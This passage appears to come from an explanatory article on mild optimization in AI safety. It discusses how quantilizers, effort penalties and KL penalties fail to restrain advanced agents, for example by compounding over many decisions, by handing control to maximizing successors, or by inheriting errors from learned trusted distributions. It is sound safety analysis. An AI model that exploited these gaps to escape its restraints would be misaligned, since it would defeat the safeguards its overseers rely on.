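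A quantilizer's guarantee weakens when it makes many decisions. Choosing three actions in a row from the top tenth can make a harmful sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI replies that if handing control to a maximizer would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that an effort penalty may be more stable, because the agent is still maximizing its objective and doesn't have a special decision procedure to preserve. That advantage disappears if the penalty doesn't cover the successor's thinking.

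Producing the trusted distribution also takes training, which has to be counted. A model that predicts what people would do in a wide range of situations may take as much training as any large language model, and the agent that uses it inherits its mistakes. Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions, but the model of that person puts the chance at one in 1,000. Picking from the top tenth could raise the chance to 1%, a thousand times the person's own rate.

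Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a related problem with KL penalties. They proved that when the reference is a learned model that predicts a trusted policy, keeping an advanced agent close to that model no longer reliably controls its behavior. Current systems are too weak to fail exactly as the theory describes, but an experiment with a language model suggested the problem could matter in practice.

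Charging for the training of a trusted distribution would penalize a developer for making this safeguard more accurate, but exempting that training would let the developer move optimization into the distribution. If the "trusted" actions were the best results of a hard search, even a random choice among them would be extreme, and the top tenth would be more extreme.
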